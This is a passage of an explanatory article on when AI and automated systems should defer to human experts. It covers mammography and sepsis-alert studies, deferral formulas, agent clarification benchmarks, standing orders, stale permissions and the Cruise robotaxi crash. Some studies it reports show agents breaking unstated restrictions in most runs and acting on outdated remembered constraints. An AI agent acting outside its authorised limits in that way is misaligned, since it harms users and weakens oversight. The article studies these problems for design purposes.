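The first two rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the other three from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The last row, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, was the trial's main outcome because the readers may have missed some of these cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to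 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so the trial shows that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Compared with CoDoC, the Swedish procedure saved less work and kept a person involved in every decision. Its results are far more trustworthy, since radiologists used it in a trial that randomly assigned women to have their scans read with or without it. The trial can't show which part of the procedure led to the extra cancers being found, though. The AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, and the marking may well account for most of the improvement. In addition, 16 radiologists did all the readings at one centre, with one make of scanner and one AI system.

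### Why a mammogram can wait

Sweden invites women under 55 for screening every 18 months and older women every two years. Waiting three more days for someone to read a scan adds about half a per cent to the shorter interval. That delay still matters to a woman who has cancer or is anxious about the result, but it rarely changes what the doctor can do for her.

Time also makes it easier to get a good answer. The radiologists in the trial worked through lists of scans in reading sessions, so nobody had to interrupt another task to review a scan the AI had deferred. If a scan was difficult, two of them could discuss it in a meeting. If the picture was poor, they could invite the woman back for another.

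In the loss formula, *c(x)* is then almost entirely the radiologists' time. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help decide where to spend that time, but it provides no evidence about how well the same arrangement would work if the answer were needed in ten minutes.

### How soon doctors answer a sepsis alert

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics are important. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis at five US hospitals. When it raises an alert, a doctor or another qualified clinician can open its analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Some defibrillators can give a shock without a person's approval, but TREWS can't start treatment, so it depends completely on someone responding to the alert.

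The hospitals' records from April 2018 to March 2020 provide a rare measurement of how quickly clinicians respond to alerts in ordinary work. TREWS flagged 31,591 hospital visits. Clinicians recorded an answer within an hour for 53 per cent of them, within three hours for 73 per cent, and eventually for 89 per cent. A system that needed an answer within an hour would have gone without one for nearly half of these visits.

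Of 9,805 visits that researchers later classified as sepsis, TREWS flagged 8,033 and clinicians confirmed 5,388, or 55 per cent of the total. Clinicians may have been right to dismiss some alerts at the time, because a patient can develop sepsis after the alert. They were more likely to respond in time if they worked in the emergency department or had recently dealt with another alert, and less likely after many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

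In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of patient outcomes with TREWS, which had monitored 590,736 people. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7 per cent lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those without a confirmation in that time. In the 2018–2020 records, patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours also had their first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier.

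### Could busy wards explain the difference in deaths?

The researchers describe the difference in mortality only as an association. Freethink notes that patients whose alerts went unanswered may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams, which could have affected their chances of survival with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a quiet ward and a busy ward each have 1,000 flagged patients, and the speed of confirmation does not affect survival. The quiet ward confirms 80 per cent of alerts within three hours, and 10 per cent of its patients die. The busy ward confirms 40 per cent in that time, and 16 per cent of its patients die. If researchers combine the two wards, mortality is 12.0 per cent among patients with a quick confirmation and 14.5 per cent among the rest, so quick confirmation appears to reduce deaths by 17 per cent.

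Some evidence supports the effect of crowding assumed in this example. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* (2026) cites a study of four hospitals in which crowding delayed the assessment of patients with sepsis but hardly affected the time from the end of the assessment until antibiotics were given. Confirming an alert is part of the assessment, so crowding could easily delay it, along with other care the patient needs.

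Differences in how ill the patients were could also distort the comparison. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if a patient with sepsis was already severely ill or lacked the typical symptoms. Severely ill patients die more often, and dismissed alerts count as unconfirmed, so this would make quick confirmation look better than it is. If staff instead rush to the patients who are obviously dying, quick confirmation will look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for the severity recorded in the notes, but not for everything a nurse can see at the bedside.

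Answering quickly may still be useful. Earlier antibiotics plausibly saved lives, but the benefit could be well below 18.7 per cent.

### What happened when researchers switched alerts on at random

Random assignment removes most of these problems, because busy wards and severely ill patients are likely to be spread evenly between the groups. Few studies of alerts have used random assignment, and few have measured patients' treatment. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only 3 of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts reported real-world outcomes. The 2026 internal medicine review describes two randomised studies, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, describes a third.

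| Alert | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis flag in the patient's record, plus an automatic message to a pharmacist | 285 emergency patients with it, 313 without | Median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours |
| Sepsis alert in a Thai emergency department | 256 patients with it, 318 without | Antibiotics within 1 hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, and within 3 hours from 89.0% to 94.5% |
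| Visible septic shock alert | Sites switched it on in random order | Early treatment was 39.0% against 38.9%, with no material effect on time to antibiotics |

In the Thai trial, the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, a change that *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 overview, reports as not significant. But the share of patients who waited more than three hours halved, from 11.0 to 5.5 per cent, which a designer who looked only at the median would have missed. The alert may have mattered most for patients the staff would otherwise have noticed late.

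The first alert in the table also went to a pharmacist, so a second person knew that the antibiotic was due. Similarly, in another study from the third review, a nurse and a doctor had to meet to discuss any patient whose risk of deterioration passed a set level. Among patients close to that level, the meeting was associated with a 10.4 percentage point reduction in escalations of care. An alert may work better if it gives somebody a definite task, but these are only two studies, and neither compared the alert with and without the task.

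Even the randomised studies measured response latency only indirectly. The time from arrival to antibiotics includes the wait for a doctor, the examination, the order and the injection, and part of it passes before the alert appears, so a 42-minute fall doesn't show how quickly anybody read the alert. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of Korean hospitals, also did not directly measure whether staff had acknowledged the alerts. After the hospitals introduced the software, staff stepped up antibiotic treatment 2.6 hours sooner after an alert, but the difference was not statistically significant.

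### Adding delay to the deferral rule

The clinical studies in which a system chooses between its own answer and a doctor's mostly use old records or simulated experts, and none of those described here shows how accurate doctors are when they must reply within minutes. The sepsis studies involve doctors under real pressure, but the systems only alert them, so the studies can't show when a system should have acted alone.

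None of the three main systems accounts for the doctor's delay in its rule for when to ask. CoDoC can apply a penalty to each deferral, but its training data do not include times. The Swedish trial used fixed risk scores. The TREWS team set the alert level at each hospital to catch 80 per cent of sepsis cases, regardless of how busy the staff were.

The formula already has room for delay, because *c(x)* can differ from case to case. Suppose an answer arrives in time with probability *q*, the wait does an expected harm of *w(x)*, and the model decides by itself if the answer is late. Asking is then worthwhile if

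q × [P(model wrong | x) − P(expert wrong | x)] > c(x) + w(x)

Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of urgent cases and a doctor in 2 per cent, with a penalty of 0.03 for consulting the doctor and an expected harm of 0.02 from waiting. The system should ask only if *q*, the chance of an answer in time, is above 62.5 per cent. If doctors answered as quickly as they answered TREWS, a one-hour deadline would be too short, because only 53 per cent of answers would arrive in time. With a three-hour deadline, 73 per cent would arrive in time, which would justify asking if the longer wait did no extra harm.

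If rushing raised the doctor's error rate from 2 to 5 per cent, even a doctor who always replied in time would improve the result by only 0.05, which equals the penalty for asking.

### What to ask a vendor to show

A buyer can't judge a deferring system from its overall accuracy. The following requests should reveal most of the weaknesses described above.

1. Error rates for the model and for your kind of staff on the same deferred cases. If the staff are no better on those cases, there is no reason to send them.

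2. The accuracy of the model on deferred cases when nobody answers. Ask also what the system does if the AI itself fails.

3. Response times from a site that already uses the system, measured from the alert to a recorded answer. They should include unanswered alerts and show nights and busy days separately. Time to treatment is worth having too, but it is no substitute.

4. The accuracy of answers that arrived within the deadline, since old records may contain only unhurried opinions.

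5. The cost that the system assigns to a consultation and to a minute of waiting. If the vendor has no figure for waiting, ask them to rerun the results with a few plausible ones and show how often the system would still ask.

6. A test of the best possible deferral rule on your own past cases, like the one for the tuberculosis systems. If even a rule that has seen the answers barely beats the AI alone, sending doubtful cases to doctors will add work and little else. If you need a person involved for other reasons, you can at least stop counting on them for accuracy.

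7. The number of patients with the disease in each test, and not just the total number of patients. Thousands of scans may contain only 30 cancers.

8. A prospective comparison, preferably randomised, in a setting with a similar time budget to yours. A vendor with excellent results in screening has not yet shown that the system is suitable for an emergency department. If no such study exists, the vendor could run the system silently for a few months, so that you can compare its decisions with what your staff did and when they did it. A silent run can't show how staff will react to its questions, so the first weeks of real use need close monitoring as well.

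## Asking before the decision becomes urgent

The deferral rules in the clinical studies compare the model with the doctor on the current case. A system that follows such a rule may not ask until the case has become difficult, when the doctor may have few good options left. To decide whether to ask earlier, the system has to compare asking now with acting alone for one more step and then asking if necessary.

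Suppose a model chooses a patient's medication every month. The patient will stay well this month whatever the treatment, but the infection has a 30 per cent chance of becoming resistant by next month if the model chooses, and 10 per cent if a doctor does. Resistance does 20 points of harm, and a doctor consulted next month could still prevent 8 of them.

The expected harm is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points if the model chooses now and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 if the doctor does. Asking now is therefore worthwhile if the consultation itself does less than 2.4 points of harm. A rule based only on this month's outcomes gives no reason to ask, because the patient is equally well this month either way. If the doctor could still prevent 18 of the 20 points next month, asking now would reduce the expected harm by only 0.4 points. The case for asking early depends mostly on how much of the harm the doctor could no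 longer prevent later.

### Comparing "now" with "one step later"

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turn this comparison into a method called Sequential Learning-to-Defer. It starts from a treatment model that nobody may change, perhaps for regulatory reasons, and from records of treatment at the place that wants to use it. For a patient in state *s* at step *t*, the system defers if

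P(V_model(s, t) < V_clinician(s, t) − c) > τ

Each *V* is the total benefit the patient can expect from now until the end of treatment. In V_model the model chooses this step's treatment, and in V_clinician the clinician does. In both, the system defers at later steps whenever this same rule requires it, so V_model is the value of putting off the question by one step.

The cost *c* is the penalty for deferring, in the same units as the benefit. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller *c* in critical care than for a chronic illness, so that the system defers more readily. The system defers when the probability that the clinician would do better by more than *c* is above the threshold τ, for example above 40 per cent when τ is 0.4.

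The condition contains a probability because nobody knows exactly how the illness will develop. The system estimates it in four steps.

1. It fits a model of the patient's course to the records, separately for each time step, because the illness itself may change. It then draws 200 versions of this model that are all plausible given the data.
2. It starts at the last step, where there is no future left to consider, and calculates both values for every state in every version.
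3. It counts the versions in which the clinician does better by more than *c*. If there are 130 of them, the estimated probability is 65 per cent, and the system marks that state for deferral if this exceeds τ.
4. It moves back one step and repeats the calculation, using the deferral decisions it has already worked out for the later steps, until it reaches the first one.

Working backwards lets a danger late in treatment influence early decisions. Joshi and colleagues tested this in an artificial environment with one bad state, where the model's mistakes in three earlier states made the bad one more likely. Their method deferred in those three states, while a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred only in the bad state.

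### What early deferral gained on HIV records

The first of two HIV studies used records of 32,960 patients, with measurements every four to six months for an average of 14 years. The model followed a first-line drug treatment. Deferring meant using a second-line treatment that clinicians had supplied for patients whose virus might have become resistant.

| Method | Value (higher is better) | Decisions deferred |
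|---|---|---|
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 14.8 | 34% |
| Clinician policy alone | 14.1 | all |
| Same method, assuming the virus doesn't change | 11.0 | 63% |
| Same method, considering only the immediate reward | 9.7 | 53% |
| Same method, with 1 version of the patient model instead of 200 | 9.3 | 52% |
| Treatment model alone | 5.8 | none |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 3.8 | 29% |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 40% |

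The gap between 14.8 and 3.8 or 3.3 overstates the benefit of looking ahead, because the two older methods were not built for sequences of decisions and did worse here than never asking. The version that considers only the immediate reward is a fairer comparison, and it still scored 5 points less than the full method. The full method's lead over the clinician policy is small enough that the margins of error overlap, but even matching that policy while using it for only a third of decisions would be useful.

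These values are estimates from past records, and no patient received treatment on the system's advice. Joshi and colleagues simulated patients with a model fitted to the records, and warn that errors in that model could bias the results. The table also shows each method at its best settings, which a hospital would have to find.

Looking ahead doesn't always make much difference. In a diabetes simulator, where the effects of insulin appear quickly, the full method scored 36.9 and the version that considered only the immediate reward scored 36.8.

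The method also assumes that the clinician's decision takes effect in the same step as the question, which is reasonable when a step lasts several months. If an answer takes three steps to arrive, a designer should calculate both values with the clinician taking over three steps after the question. The system will then ask earlier to allow for the delay. The stopping rule described earlier applies once the system has asked.

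### Giving AI agents missing information at different times

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much less an answer helps when it arrives late. They ran AI agents more than 6,000 times on 84 task variants whose instructions lacked a goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. In some runs, it arrived in a message from the "user" after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions the task normally took. In others, the agents had it from the start or never received it.

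In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the agents chose JSON, a format for programmers. When they were told early on that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, they produced it from the start. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When they were told 90 per cent of the way through, all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

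The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

| Missing item | From the start | At 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
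| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task nearly doubled the agent's success rate, but learning it at 70 per cent brought no gain. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking for missing inputs can wait until about halfway. Their figures support this better for code repair than for MCP-Atlas, where most of the gain from supplying those inputs had disappeared by 30 per cent.

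The paper's table contradicts the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, constraints supplied 90 per cent of the way through gave 0.68, against 0.56 without them, and late goals and inputs also helped. Only late inputs on MCP-Atlas fell clearly below the baseline, and that difference amounts to about two of 28 combinations of task and model, so it could easily be chance.

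Late information may help more with code because an agent can edit a program it has already written. The set-up may also explain part of the benefit. Some code repairs normally took a single action, so the "10 per cent" and "90 per cent" messages both arrived at the first action.

On the third benchmark, a set of office tasks, the agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference. The share of actions wasted before the message arrived still rose, from zero when it came at the 10 per cent mark to 22 per cent when it came at the 90 per cent mark.

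Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound. If *C(t)* is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The bound treats work that depends on the answer as lost, which is too pessimistic when the agent can revise that work. But it suggests that the agent should ask before the first action that depends on the answer and is hard to undo, which is a more useful rule than a fixed percentage.

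### When agents ask by themselves

In a further 300 sessions on the office tasks, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 did so in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool, but didn't say when. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded less often, completing 3 per cent of its sessions compared with Claude's 11 per cent.

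Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures don't describe current agents. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models in October 2026, each with four *harnesses*, the programs that run a model and manage its tools. When instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. The harness mattered more than the model, so a designer may be able to change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

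The agents were worst at handling missing restrictions. When the request left out a rule about what they were allowed to do, they completed 78 per cent of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but complied with all the restrictions in only 5 per cent of runs. They also rarely asked. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has nothing specific to be unsure about, so a scheme that relies on the agent's uncertainty to prompt questions will miss the problem.

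Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when a restriction was missing. They assume that an agent does as well after an answer as it would have with full instructions. An experiment by Gulati and colleagues suggests that this assumption is optimistic if the agent asks late.

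### Standing orders for paramedics and nurses

An agent can ask about its goal just before it starts. In medicine, people have long given answers months or years ahead, before anyone knows which patient they will apply to. They do this through *standing orders*, written instructions that let paramedics or nurses give specified treatments without first consulting a doctor. The equivalent for a machine is a standing authorisation, which a later section covers.

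Paramedics can instead call a doctor from the scene. *On-line medical command in theory and practice* (Erder, Davidson and Cheney, 1989) examines a system that often required such calls. Crews that called stayed at the scene eight minutes longer on average, and the doctors departed from the written protocol in only 3.7 per cent of calls. Some of the extra time was probably due to more complicated patients. *Standing orders* reports that when another service replaced most of its compulsory calls with standing orders, time at the scene fell by just 68 seconds. Doctors' errors also fell, from 4.4 to 1.2 per cent of ambulance runs, perhaps partly because doctors gave fewer orders.

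*Comparison of Interventions in Prehospital Care by Standing Orders* (1994) gives the best measure of how well these advance answers fit later patients. Across 1,008 cases, paramedics gave 93.5 per cent of treatments under standing orders. Doctors gave orders by radio or telephone in 143 cases, and in 61 of them they added something potentially useful that the standing orders didn't cover or the paramedic hadn't done. Those 61 were 6 per cent of all cases, but over 40 per cent of the cases with doctors' orders. About a third of the doctors' orders only repeated what the standing orders already required or allowed.

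The 6 per cent may understate how often the fit was poor, because no doctor gave orders in the other 865 cases, and one might have added something there too. Outcomes elsewhere are reassuring. In *Implementation of standing field treatment protocols* (2001), hospitals reported back on 1,450 cases and found three with incorrect treatment, none of which resulted in harm. *On-line medical control versus protocol-based prehospital care* (Rottman, Schriger and Charlop, 1997) found that protocols for three common complaints led to slightly more appropriate treatment than live advice.

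The calls that ambulance crews still make to doctors show which decisions are hard to settle in advance. Rai, Tennyson and Marshall (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls*, listened to a year's recordings of calls from ambulance services that mostly worked under standing orders. Crews used the doctors' telephone line in under 1 per cent of responses, though they could also radio the hospital, and the recordings don't include those conversations. A third of the recorded calls were about patients who refused to go to hospital. Someone then has to judge whether the patient is fit to make that decision, which is hard to write into a standing order.

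The tests nurses order under standing orders also seem to match what doctors would have ordered. *The cost-effectiveness of upfront point-of-care testing in the emergency department* cites a study in which 98 per cent of patients who did not get tests under standing orders had similar tests once a doctor saw them. *Exploring the implementation of nurses' advanced competencies in emergency departments* reviews another study, in which doctors judged over 95 per cent of nurse-ordered X-rays adequate. *Identifying Barriers and Enablers for Nurse‐Initiated Care for Designing Implementation at Scale* reports faster pain relief and treatment with nurse-initiated care, but also that protocols vary between hospitals and staff use them inconsistently.

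### Advance directives

An *advance directive* records which treatments a person would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. As *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments in advance decisions* explains, people state these preferences for hypothetical situations, and doctors rely on them when one of those situations occurs.

Patients often leave no advance directive to rely on. Alonso, Dörr and Szabo (2017), in *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke*, reviewed 143 patients who died on a German stroke unit. Families reported a signed directive for only 42. Alonso and colleagues add that even when a patient has a directive, standardised forms often fail to support the patient's wishes.

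People also change their minds. According to *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, earlier reviews found preferences to be stable, but they relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Studies that asked more often and for longer found that preferences change. One explanation is *projection bias*, the tendency to assume you will keep wanting what you want now, even if your health and mood change. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* adds that a choice about a particular treatment doesn't always reflect the person's underlying values. A directive can therefore misrepresent even a patient who never changes their mind.

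Advance directives thus seem to fit much less well than standing orders, although researchers haven't compared the two on the same measure. There is good reason to expect a difference, because a doctor who writes an order for chest pain has seen many patients with it and can revise the order after seeing more. Someone who writes a directive about dementia has never had it and usually can't correct the document once it applies. A paramedic can also recognise an unusual case and call for help, while a patient who needs the directive can no longer explain what they meant.

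For a designer, this favours asking in advance about situations that recur and that the system can recognise reliably. Asking people how they will feel in circumstances they have never experienced needs much more caution.

### Needless questions, stale answers and unpictured consent

Most advance answers go unused. If an emergency has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, 19 out of 20 answers about it are wasted, and the questions take up attention the same person needs for other questions. Simply asking less often won't solve this. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, tested several methods on both vague and complete instructions. Even when agents using different methods asked about vague instructions equally often, they differed considerably in how well they judged whether a question was needed. A buyer should therefore find out how often an agent asks when instructions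 are complete, as well as when they are vague.

Answers also go out of date, and agents may not check whether they have. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six remembered facts and let them look up the source of only two before making a business decision. One fact was a warning against a certain kind of discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The models looked it up in about one case in five, and roughly three decisions in four followed the outdated version. When Nakayashiki used one of the two look-ups to check the warning, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

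A one-sentence instruction to prioritize checking memories that limit a possible action worked about as well. Showing the date of the latest record next to each memory made no meaningful difference. An expiry date that an agent can see but may ignore could therefore be of little use, and it is safer for the software to block expired answers.

The scenario was artificial, and Nakayashiki makes no claim about how often such warnings go out of date in practice. The stale answers also made the models too cautious about something that was now allowed. The opposite mistake, acting on withdrawn permission, could do far more harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permission but almost none to let it expire.

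An answer can go out of date even if the person who gave it hasn't changed their mind. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of an approved customer-service operation that issues a refund. After a software update, the operation keeps its name but also exports data. Asking again after every update would lead to many needless questions, but relying on the name alone would let the export through. *Matoi* proposes reusing an approval only if there is evidence that the action still has the consequences somebody approved, and otherwise refusing.

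Sometimes the answer was poor from the start because the person never pictured what they were agreeing to. In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, people changed their treatment preferences after watching a short film about dementia care. The film showed that a person with dementia can still have a good quality of life, and a bleaker film might have moved preferences the other way. The change shows that many of the first answers rested on a vague idea of dementia, but not that the second answers were right. The study recommends specific, realistic scenarios in place of sweeping statements such as a refusal of all life-saving treatment in case of dementia.

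Someone who ticks "cancel bookings if necessary" for a travel agent program is in much the same position. They may be thinking of a restaurant table when they tick the box, but the program may later cancel a non-refundable flight.

### Choosing what to ask in advance

A designer can weigh these costs for each situation that might become urgent. Let *p* be the chance that it arises and *k* the cost of one question. Let *L* be the loss that a correct answer prevents, compared with letting the system guess, and *q* the chance that an answer would still arrive in time if the system asked on the spot. An answer given in advance is still valid with probability *v*, and following an outdated one does *D* more harm than guessing. Asking in advance is better than waiting to ask if

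p × [(v − q) × L − (1 − v) × D] > k × (1 − p)

The right-hand side reflects that a system that waits has to ask only if the situation arises. If people nearly always answer in time, *q* is close to *v*, and there is little reason to ask early.

Suppose an AI agent is managing a trip while its user is on an overnight flight. Each question takes attention worth 2 euros to the user, and 90 per cent of advance answers will still be valid when they are needed.

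| Situation | p | q | L | D | Left side | Right side | Ask in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed connection, with ten minutes to accept a new flight | 10% | 10% | €200 | €50 | 15.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Cheap upgrade on offer during the flight | 30% | 10% | €5 | €5 | 1.05 | 1.4 | No |
| Hotel full after the user has landed | 2% | 80% | €100 | €50 | 0.1 | 1.96 | No |

Asking about the connection would be worthwhile even if the chance of missing it were only 1.3 per cent. The upgrade is three times as likely but too trivial to ask about, and the user can deal with the hotel problem when it arises.

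The full procedure is then as follows.

1. List the situations in which the time budget would be shorter than people's usual response latency. Past incidents and old requests for help are good places to look. Add the rules that the system must not break, since an agent is unlikely to ask about a rule it has never heard of.

2. Ask about the situations that pass the test above. If the estimates are rough, try a low and a high value for *p* and see whether the decision changes.

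3. Describe each situation concretely, including what the system will do after each answer and what it can't undo. Offer "ask me at the time" as an option, and tell the person what will happen if they don't reply.

4. Send the question early enough for slow answers, using a high percentile of response latency and not the average. Settle the goal before work starts, and ask for inputs before the first step that uses them. If the chance has passed, ask anyway as long as the work can still be revised.

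5. Store the answer together with the conditions it depends on and an expiry date. An advance answer becomes worse than guessing once its chance of being valid falls below D/(L + D). If 5 per cent of the remaining valid answers go out of date each month, that happens after about 13 months when *D* equals *L*, but after only about four when *D* is four times as large.

6. Confirm the answer before it expires if the conditions change. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent system for AI agents, requires fresh consent when the relevant policy changes or when the agent starts to act for a different person. It also records the agent's model, tools and settings, so that a bank, for example, could insist on new consent after any change to them. Show the person the old answer and what has changed, so that confirming takes seconds.

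7. Decide what happens when an answer has expired or doesn't fit. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) refuses any action whose permission has lapsed, and if information is missing but may still arrive, it holds the action with a deadline and a rule for what to do when the deadline passes. The ambulance protocols of Wichita-Sedgwick County EMS System's *Wichita Sedgwick County EMS System Full Protocol Book* tell crews to consult somebody before departing from them if that is practical, and otherwise to report the departure as soon as possible.

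8. Review the list regularly. Count the urgent situations that nobody had foreseen, and ask people afterwards whether they would give the same answer again. If many would not, shorten the expiry dates or stop asking that question in advance.

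## Choosing what to do while waiting, when stopping can do harm

Designers who ask in advance what a system should do will still miss some urgent situations. The system then has to ask on the spot and do something until a person replies. Stopping has effects of its own, though many designers choose it as the holding action because a stopped machine seems to be doing nothing. It is safe only if the stopped state is stable, meaning nothing gets worse while it lasts, and harms nobody else. A robot lawnmower that stops in the middle of a lawn meets both conditions, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway meets neither.

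Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can respond to a fault by shutting down into a harmless state. If a lift loses power, for example, its brakes hold it in place and the passengers are unhurt. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working despite the fault, like a ventilator that breathes for an unconscious patient. Many systems are fail-safe only some of the time. Stopping a car is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous in a tunnel. One way to check whether it is safe to stop and wait is to imagine that the overseer takes an hour to answer and work out who would be worse off by then.

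### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. One of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came with a technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline.

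The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit them there before the Cruise car did. The times below count from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
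| −0.3 | The car's software recognises a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
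| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Koopman recommends assuming that the published material puts Cruise in the best possible light. The main sequence of events is still solid, because it appears in both the official account by California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company had to file with NHTSA.

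Koopman argues that the car could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. The dragging happened because the car's own fallback set it moving again after it had stopped. According to the recall report, the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and therefore pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise says its corrected software would have kept the car stationary. The DMV wrote in its suspension order, as quoted by KQED, that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made the injuries much worse, though it is hard to separate the injuries caused by the impact from those caused by the dragging.

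In a statement quoted by CalMatters (2023), Cruise said the car had tried to pull over to avoid causing further road safety issues. Robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco before, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the fallback's design. Leaving the lane is usually the right thing to do if a car has only scraped another car's door, but it is one of the worst things to do when a person is under the car.

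### What would have kept the car still

The software had to locate the pedestrian, and it had several clues. It had been tracking a pedestrian nearby until shortly before the impact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Two seconds after the car moved off, a front wheel spun because the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement. The software treated this as a problem with the car's motion and slowed the car, which may have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

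The car moved because it had not recognised anybody in the way. Koopman recommends a better rule, that after a collision no car should move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. If the software loses track of a pedestrian right beside the car at the moment of a collision, it should treat that as evidence that the person is underneath.

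A person could also have supplied the missing information. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving, and remote staff connected at most 3.2 seconds after it had first stopped. They reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their advice would have been justified. Waiting might not have been enough by itself, since Cruise's remote staff at first described the crash as a minor collision. They might have said yes if asked "Can the car pull over?" A safer question would have been "Can you confirm that nobody is under the car?", with the car staying put unless the answer was a clear yes.

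Cruise estimated that this fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Pausing can still be worthwhile despite this low rate, because a pause is needed only after collisions, which are also rare. Suppose that moving with a person under the car does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute, and that waiting a minute reveals the person half the time. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 5,000.

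Staying still was harmful too, because the car had come to its final stop with one tyre on the pedestrian's leg. Even so, the best thing to do while waiting was to stay put and call the emergency services at once. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did so. A bystander made the call about two minutes after the impact, and the rescuers who arrived six minutes later asked the remote staff to keep the car in place.

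### A minimal risk condition without a minimum

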